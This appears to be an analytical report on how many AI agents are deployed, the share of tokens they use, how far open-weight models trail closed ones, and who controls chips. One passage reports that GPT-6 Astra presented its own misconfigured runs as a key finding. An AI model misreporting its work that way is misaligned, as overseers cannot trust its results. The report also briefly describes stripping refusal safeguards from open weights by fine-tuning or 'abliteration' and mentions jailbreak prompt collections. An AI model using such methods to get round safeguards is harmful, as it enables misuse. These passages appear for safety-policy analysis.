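Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that about 15% of the executives in a Deloitte survey said their companies used several agents in a coordinated way on a large scale. Another 43% said they were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing a small number. These figures can be used to claim that only 15% of companies use agents seriously or, by combining the first two groups, that 58% have gone beyond testing. The three groups add up to 100%, so the survey probably covered only companies that were already using or testing agents. In that case, it can't show how common agents are among companies in general.

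McKinsey's 40% comes from its 2026 survey, and Inc. Russia reports that it is 13 percentage points higher than the year before. The figure covers large organisations, which have more money and more departments where someone might try an agent. "Scaling up" is also easier to claim than "coordinated use at scale", because a company can be scaling up agents in one department while the rest have none. Use also varies by country, with IDC's figure for enterprises at 27% in China, compared with 40% in the United States.

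Sceptics also cite Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. But a company that cancels two of its five projects may still end up with more agents than before if the other three grow.

These surveys count companies rather than agents, so a company with one agent counts the same as a company with 100,000. The number of agents could rise tenfold among companies that had already answered yes without changing the survey result. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, would also count once, although according to Inc. Russia 32,000 of its employees have started working with agents. Its president, Jeetu Patel, was worried about the cost because nobody knew how many tokens this would take. Cisco now gives each manager a token budget, and managers can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

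### What deployed agents do

People who build agents can say more about how they work than executives can. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agent systems and a survey of other developers, conducted from April to November 2025. The researchers recruited respondents at two events about agents, through an online course, and through their own professional networks. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 from people who explicitly said their system was in production or in a pilot. So even among people interested in building agents, only 28% clearly had one in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some of the others may have skipped this one.

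Most of the deployed systems were simple and closely supervised. Pan and colleagues found that 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. Nearly 93% served people, most often the company's own employees, and the rest served other software. Several interviewed teams had first released their agents inside the company, where mistakes do less harm and staff can check the output. These systems have little in common with the workers in Li and Bye's capacity estimate, which run day and night.

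The systems were still useful to their owners. One team used agents to prepare requests for insurance approval on behalf of doctors. Another used them to help software engineers sort through incidents. Two-thirds of survey respondents who answered a question about speed could accept waits of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams said that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. Among respondents who had compared agents with other software or human labour, 83% preferred the agents.

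Of the systems whose developers gave a number of users, 43% served hundreds of people, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. A count of systems would therefore badly understate the use of the largest ones. But fewer people answered the individual questions than the survey's headline total. For example, 67 respondents said who their main users were, and 53 gave a tolerable waiting time. If developers with many users were more willing to give a number, the survey overstates how heavily deployed agents are used.

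Pan and colleagues describe their study as evidence of how leading teams build agents, and warn against treating its percentages as estimates for agents in general. The study also covers 2025, and later models can work for longer without help. The finding most relevant to the sceptics' case is the amount of human checking. If people have to approve every tenth step, the number of agents a company can use depends on how much time its staff have, however many chips are available.

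### Two direct counts

Counts of running agents are rare. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. The company can read this number from its own systems, so it is better evidence of use than a forecast. If the number stayed at 30,000 around the clock, the agents would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees (30,000 × 4.2).

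The number is still small compared with the capacity estimates. Li and Bye's range starts at about 33 million agents, which would take 1,100 organisations each running as many agents as Anthropic does. Few organisations are likely to run that many, because Anthropic makes the models it uses and much of its work is writing software, the task for which developers use agents most. The count also leaves out everything that Anthropic's customers run, so it is weak evidence about the world total.

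The other count comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon claimed about 1.5 million agent accounts. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had left its database exposed. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how many accounts a person could register, so a short script could create agents in bulk, and it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. The 17,000 figure is closer than the 1.5 million to the number of people who were trying out agents on Moltbook, but neither figure shows how many agents were running.

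### Agents' share of the tokens

Token records are harder to inflate than registrations, because customers pay for the tokens they use. The most detailed comparison of token use by agents and people comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many companies' models through one service. According to *Agent Token Usage Reaches 5.2x of Humans, but Real Bills Are ~2x* (2026), people last used more tokens than agents on 6 February 2026. By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. Over those six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold.

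The same article gives these as weekly amounts, which can't be right. Agents and people together come to 8.7 trillion tokens, which would be only 38 trillion a month if the amounts were weekly. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's total at about 250 trillion a month, or roughly 8 trillion a day, so the figures must be daily averages taken over seven days. If IDC means tokens, the agents on this one service already use about twice as many as IDC expects from all the world's agents in 2029.

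OpenRouter also handles only roughly 1% of the world's inference, or about 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*. That weekly total is about half of Sacra's and may date from earlier in the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, while people who open ChatGPT or Gemini to ask a question don't go through it. Agents therefore probably make up a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic than of the world's.

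OpenRouter can't see directly whether a person or an agent sent a request, so it classifies each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, as agent, human or mixed. Inc. Russia reports that the classification combines seven signals, including how often the software calls tools, how many turns a conversation has and how much time passes between requests. These signals are sensible, but a script that sends thousands of documents to be summarized, one after another, might look like an agent. The five-to-one ratio also leaves out the mixed group, whose use grew 4.7-fold, and would change if OpenRouter divided that group between the other two.

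Caching weakens the comparison more. Over 85% of the agents' tokens are cached text from earlier steps, so at most 15% is new:

0.15 × 7.3 trillion ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens a day.

People used 1.4 trillion tokens, but part of that was also repeated text, because a chatbot takes in the earlier conversation with each new message. It is therefore unclear whether agents or people sent more new text. Inc. Russia reports that cached tokens account for almost all the growth in agents' use relative to people's. It also describes a consulting firm where rereading earlier exchanges made up 96% of the coding agents' input. Providers charge less for cached text, and *Agent Token Usage Reaches 5.2x of Humans, but Real Bills Are ~2x* estimates that the agents' bills are only about twice as large as people's.

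Spending is a better guide to how much customers value agents, and a ratio of two to one is still remarkable for software that few people used two years earlier. But the cached tokens also matter to anyone planning data centres, because they take up memory on the chips.

Several news outlets reported the five-to-one ratio, including Mboizi (2026) in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, but they all took it from OpenRouter, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* traces the figure to a 21 August 2026 newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that had invested in OpenRouter. Two days earlier, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had announced in *OpenRouter & Stripe* (Casado, 2026) that the payments company Stripe had signed a deal to buy OpenRouter. OpenRouter and its investors both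 benefited from evidence of fast growth. The trend was also uneven, with falls in April and July.

### The tools that agents use

Another way to look for use is to study the tools that developers give their agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. For example, a developer who wants agents to use a calendar writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers tools such as "read events" or "add event". Many developers publish their servers on public sites, where Stein could find them.

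Stein sorted the tools by what they allow an agent to do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. He estimated use from download figures in two public software libraries. The figures covered 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, or about a quarter of the collection. Action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

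Developers were increasingly choosing tools that let a model change things on a computer, which is evidence that "agent" is more than a new name for a chatbot. Most of the action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions, where mistakes can be more serious, were also growing fast. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, so the evidence is much stronger for programmers than for the wider economy.

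Stein could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and automated tests may inflate tool downloads, as they do model downloads. A share can also rise even when total use is small, so the rise from 27% to 65% shows a change in what agents can do, but not how many agents there are.

The number of tools can also overstate use, because agents now help to write them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Someone who spends an afternoon writing a tool probably needs it, but when an agent can write one in minutes, people can publish far more tools than anyone will use. The number of tools would then keep growing quickly even if demand for them didn't.

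Downloads may still give an early sign of wider use. Stein's example is a calendar tool that an outside developer published in December 2024. Anthropic added a similar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Once a tool is part of a popular product, many more people can use it, and those uses do not appear in the public download figures.

### Whether use will follow capacity

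Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply. If that continues, the chips in the capacity estimates will not sit idle. Epoch based its estimate of demand growth partly on Google's token counts and partly on an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year.

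Epoch also estimated how many tokens the world's programmers would need if they used AI as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Meta's monthly total works out to about 1 million output tokens a day per employee. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all those daily users matched Apple's or Meta's level, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's latest chips could supply only 500 million a second for the longest requests, so supply could fall well short if programmers use agents heavily.

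A sceptic can raise good objections to the second calculation. Apple's $300 is a limit, and most engineers may spend much less. Few employers can afford what Apple and Meta can, and Cisco's token budgets suggest that managers will cut back once they see the costs. The tenfold growth is harder to dismiss because it measures tokens that companies actually processed. But Google's count includes the summaries Google adds to search results, which many users never asked for, and part of the industry's growth comes from agents rereading their own histories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes articles of this kind as informal analyses that represent their authors' views, here those of Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla.

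On balance, the evidence, including Anthropic's cuts to customers' quotas, suggests that the chips will be busy, at least in the near term. Whether the agents running on them amount to a workforce depends on how often they complete a job, and the sceptics' best evidence comes from tests on real work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch tried to automate its own work in October 2026. Epoch gave each of six leading models 11 tasks typical of its work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

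In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An error like that can take up more of a supervisor's time than the agent saved, because the report looks finished.

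Epoch's November test used newer systems, and none of the six models passed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability. The test covers one small research organisation and doesn't let users check the output and ask for changes, which is how most people use agents. It is a fair test of whether an agent can replace an employee, but it doesn't show much about whether an agent can help.

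The Remote Labor Index is a larger test that covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, and the project counts as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the test first came out. Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%, but still failed at more than five projects out of six.

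Hong and colleagues think such failures may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and correct the mistakes, so an employer gains little by handing over the whole task until a model reliably meets all of them. If they are right, the use of agents will grow in jumps, one kind of task at a time, and neither the number of chips nor the average test score will predict it well. Epoch has already seen this happen with basic charts. It dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

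## The view that AI capability is spreading beyond anyone's control

A company can shut down agents that run on its own servers, but it can't do the same to a model whose weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep copying them, even after the original is deleted from a website. Some researchers and officials therefore argue that each release of an open-weight model permanently puts a level of capability beyond the control of its maker and of every government. They consider the capability of the best public model more important than the number of copies, because someone who intends harm needs only one.

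### What a developer gives up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why the institute considers the risk from releasing a model's weights irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls access to it, so the company can monitor requests, screen them with separate programs, ban users, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often remove that with further training. They can also use abliteration, which finds the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

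Safeguards may not do much even when they are intact. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the cyber-attack or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

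The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that get around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, but Z.ai can fix only the service it runs itself.

Tests at release also don't set an upper limit on what a model can do after others train its weights further. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training of that base, and reports that scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Few people who download a model have Z.ai's skill or chips, but some companies and governments do.

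### Three million entries

Hugging Face reached one million public models in September 2024. The second million took 335 days, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), which attributes much of the acceleration to small models that more people could adapt. By August 2026, the repository had 2.96 million models.

AI World describes the growth up to 2025 as exponential, but it has since been closer to linear. The second million came at about 3,000 entries a day, and in 2026 the rate was about 2,400 a day.

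An entry is a folder of files that somebody has uploaded. It may hold a base model, but more often it holds one of these:

- a fine-tune, which is a base model that someone has trained further on their own examples
- an adapter, a small file of changes that works only together with the base model
- a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine
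- a merge, which combines the weights of several models
- a duplicate of something already in the repository.

If three people each publish a model at eight levels of compression, they add 24 entries but no new capability. Many entries also attract little interest. About 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to the platform's own review of January to August 2026, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). In March, Hugging Face (2026) had put that share at about half, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

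The total is therefore a poor measure of how far dangerous capability has spread. Most of the 2,400 entries added each day could disappear without changing what anyone can do, while a single new base model from a leading developer can make a large difference.

### How one model becomes thousands

Making a derivative is cheap because the base model's developer has already paid for most of the training. The OECD's methodological note *Hugging Face* gives a standard formula for the computing needed to train a model:

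FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The note assumes 20 training tokens for each weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would train on 160 billion tokens, which takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That costs roughly $14,000 at the chip speed and 2023 rental price that the OECD uses. Fine-tuning the same model on 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words, takes 8,000 times less computing and costs less than $2. Developers now usually train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so the real difference between training and fine-tuning is larger.

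Adapters also save memory. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and a typical one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. The most common kind of adapter leaves the original table unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The two narrow tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, so the person making the adapter trains and stores only 1/256 as many.

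Uploaders can name the base model they started from, so families of models can be traced. Alibaba's Qwen family is the largest, with the 151,448 derivatives counted in August. Google's models had 82,506, according to the same review as quoted by Constellation Research, and Meta's had about 58,000. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, about 8% of all new entries. Most of the derivatives come from people outside the Qwen team. The team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

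In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, and has released more than 460 models of its own. All of these counts rely on labels, but even if the smallest is right, withdrawing a popular base model would achieve little, because thousands of people have already put versions of it online under other names.

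### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open models were years behind the frontier, publishing them would give away little that was new. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is

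lag = today's date − that earlier date.

The average was four months. Epoch had found an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

The result depends on what "significantly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous enough that an open model could catch up with a lower score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but their margins of error overlap so much that the method could treat the two as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

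The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch gives two further reasons why the four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. CAISI found signs of the first problem in GLM-5.2. It and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a public test of science questions, but on a private programming test GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

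AISI measured the lag in hacking skills. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically trained novice could do to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. No defenders were watching the network, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

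| Measured by | Capability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

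The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which dates the finding to October 2026. It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests, but it has widened slightly on Epoch's general measure. AISI also warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities, so they can't show how soon an open model could help someone make a biological weapon.

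### What a four-month lag would mean

Suppose a company releases a closed model today and testers find that it can break into well-defended networks. If open models follow at the average pace, anyone who can rent the right servers will be able to run one with the same ability, and without the original's safeguards, in about four months. At a slower pace, it would take about seven. The hardware needed to run such a model would then get cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

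Defenders have less time than the full four-month lag. If testers need a month to recognise the danger and software makers need another to write fixes, everyone else has only two months to install them. But a developer may hold a model for months before releasing it, and defenders who get early access gain that time.

The average can also be badly wrong for a particular capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a four-month lag, an equivalent open model would have appeared in August. GLM-5.3 came out that month, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese open models as closing in on the American frontier. But Epoch's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before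 the jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the latest closed models. Defenders therefore seem to have had more than four months this time, but they may not get as long next time.

### The hardware that the largest models need

Having the weights is no use without a machine that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes

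2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips,

before counting the caches for each session. Compressing the weights to half a byte brings this down to about 18. GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai also published, has 320 billion weights and would need two or three chips when compressed to the same degree. These are very different from the models that most people download. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%.

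Few individuals can buy 35 such chips, but many can rent them or pay someone else to run the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can still monitor people who use its own service, but not those who rent chips and load the weights themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying for the chips, however, and could refuse to serve them.

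The makers of the largest open models can't control them after release, but for the first months the owners of large data centres can still limit who runs them at scale. That limit weakens as smaller models catch up.

### Preventing the spread

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare the most dangerous AI systems to the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which rival states have cooperated to keep from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers to protect model weights from theft, and AI systems to have safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights of a model with catastrophic capabilities would defeat the last two measures.

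Only a small number of companies can train a base model near the frontier, and governments know who they are, so this approach doesn't require policing three million repository entries. Hardware requirements also help, because a model that needs dozens of chips to run is easier to keep from a terrorist group than one that runs on a laptop.

The lag is harder to deal with. Open developers caught up with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 by training their own models, without access to those models' weights. Guarding weights against theft therefore can't prevent the spread unless every company a few months behind also agrees not to publish its own. Many of those companies are Chinese. Chinese developers released the largest open model in almost every month of 2026, and Rai reports that American export controls don't appear to be slowing them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly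 doesn't cover open ones.

Developers may still accept shorter delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released them after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and neither has a planned end date for its restrictions.

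### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments can delay the spread but not stop it. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she writes that the first system with a new capability is expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. As more people become able to build or run an equivalent, stopping them all would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences. AISI similarly sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

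Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the defence. A browser maker can find and fix a flaw and update most users in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to replace it in a year. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes this comparison in The Next Web and notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. Defences against biological weapons, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, may need new laws and would probably take longer still. In that case, Toner's plan would work only if the preparations began before the dangerous capability appeared.

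Even quick security fixes carry a risk if they become public before users receive them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The buffer for those flaws was the few days or weeks between a fix's publication and its delivery, regardless of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. Software makers could respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which is the kind of adaptation Toner has in mind.

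Non-proliferation and adaptation conflict less in practice than in principle. When a developer withholds its weights, defenders have more time to put protections in place, and the limit on chips gives them extra time against the largest models. The two sides disagree mainly about how much governments should give up to extend the delay, since permanent controls would also block legitimate uses.

### The case for publishing weights

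Defenders of openness say that it prevents a few companies or countries from deciding who may use AI. Hugging Face points out that a government can adapt an open model under its own laws and run it on its own machines. The argument became stronger in the summer of 2026, when the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, because nobody can cut off a model that users have already downloaded. But a country without enough chips must rely on somebody else's servers to get much use from a 2.8-trillion-weight model. Licences can also limit the benefit. Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed.

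Openness also lets outsiders inspect models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, it needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't make. But the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that a publicly available model isn't necessarily open in a meaningful way. Researchers can use a model's weights to test what it does, but the weights don't show what data it was trained on.

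The claim that publishing a model adds little risk beyond what is already available is true of most releases. Another compressed copy of Qwen, for example, helps an attacker very little. The claim is much weaker for a model that is more capable than any earlier open one. An equally capable closed model may have been on sale for four months, but SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 shows that the closed model may refuse far more requests. The added risk is therefore larger when closed models' safeguards work well, and smaller when those safeguards are easy to get around.

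Open models can also help with defence. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's team tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack code. The models' safeguards blocked the request, so the team finished the work with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, and one incident isn't enough to show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. The incident does show that a safeguard may be unable to distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone preparing one. Registration schemes like those of OpenAI and Anthropic could give approved defenders the same help, but a team that discovers a break-in may not have time to apply.

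## The view that a few companies hold the capability behind the many copies

Anyone can copy public weights, but many of the agents that people use run on models whose weights stay with the company that trained them. People who worry about concentration therefore consider the number of copies a poor guide to who controls AI. If ten thousand businesses run their own agents on the same rented model, its developer can raise the price, change how the agents behave or withdraw the model for all of them at once. The number of agents can keep growing while the number of companies that control the underlying models stays the same or falls. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three families of models.

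Control could be concentrated in the models or in the chips that run them. The evidence on models comes mostly from download data and is weaker than the evidence on chips.

### Who gets the downloads

Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that its 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. The Open Source Initiative has repeated the claim in rounded form. It appears to be a mistake. The same percentage appears in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which Hugging Face employees helped to write, but there it belongs to 2,875 models. The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and merged the lists. The platform had 1.88 million models at the time, so the share of models that received half of the downloads was

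2,875 ÷ 1,880,000 ≈ 0.15%.

Downloads are still very concentrated. By August 2026, according to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of them.

Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, including requests that only check a file without fetching it. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads of one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download of a model per user per day, and reports only 2.2 billion downloads over five years for all the models it covered. Most of the 1.55 billion are therefore probably repeat requests from automated systems.

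That small model is also typical of what people download. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and many of them are components of other software. For example, an embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find similar texts. It can't hold a conversation or act as an agent, so the company behind a popular embedding model has little power over anyone's agents. About half of the downloads in the sample of 2,875 models were of models that only encode text or images in this way.

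*Economies of Open Intelligence* also tracks how concentration has changed. The researchers counted only downloads from each model's first year, to reduce the effect of automated requests. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, thousands of volunteers began publishing adapted versions, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together took 14% of downloads.

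The result depends partly on whether a derivative is credited to whoever uploaded it or to whoever trained its base model. A volunteer group that repackages other developers' models for home computers had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any company. Influence looks widely spread when uploaders get the credit. Crediting the base model's developer instead leaves fewer developers, mostly large companies, and is better for judging who controls capability, because the volunteers can compress or adapt a model but couldn't have trained it.

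Download counts also leave out closed models. Closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, according to earlier research cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share rose while the world's stock of chips was growing fast. Google alone owns computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design.

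"Own" has a loose meaning here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors hold part of some data centres, and that the estimates credit rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. The distinction matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave separate estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

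| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceX |

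OpenAI's figure is among the more certain ones because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. They could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these amounts into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far because Epoch knows that part of the industry best.

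The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used

6.1 ÷ 16 ≈ 38%

of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Epoch's conclusion that the leading developers use less than half is therefore likely but not secure. The rest of the chips serve smaller developers, people who run open-weight models, and systems that generate images or study proteins. Meta and Google also use a great many to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

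### Why the leading developers' share may rise

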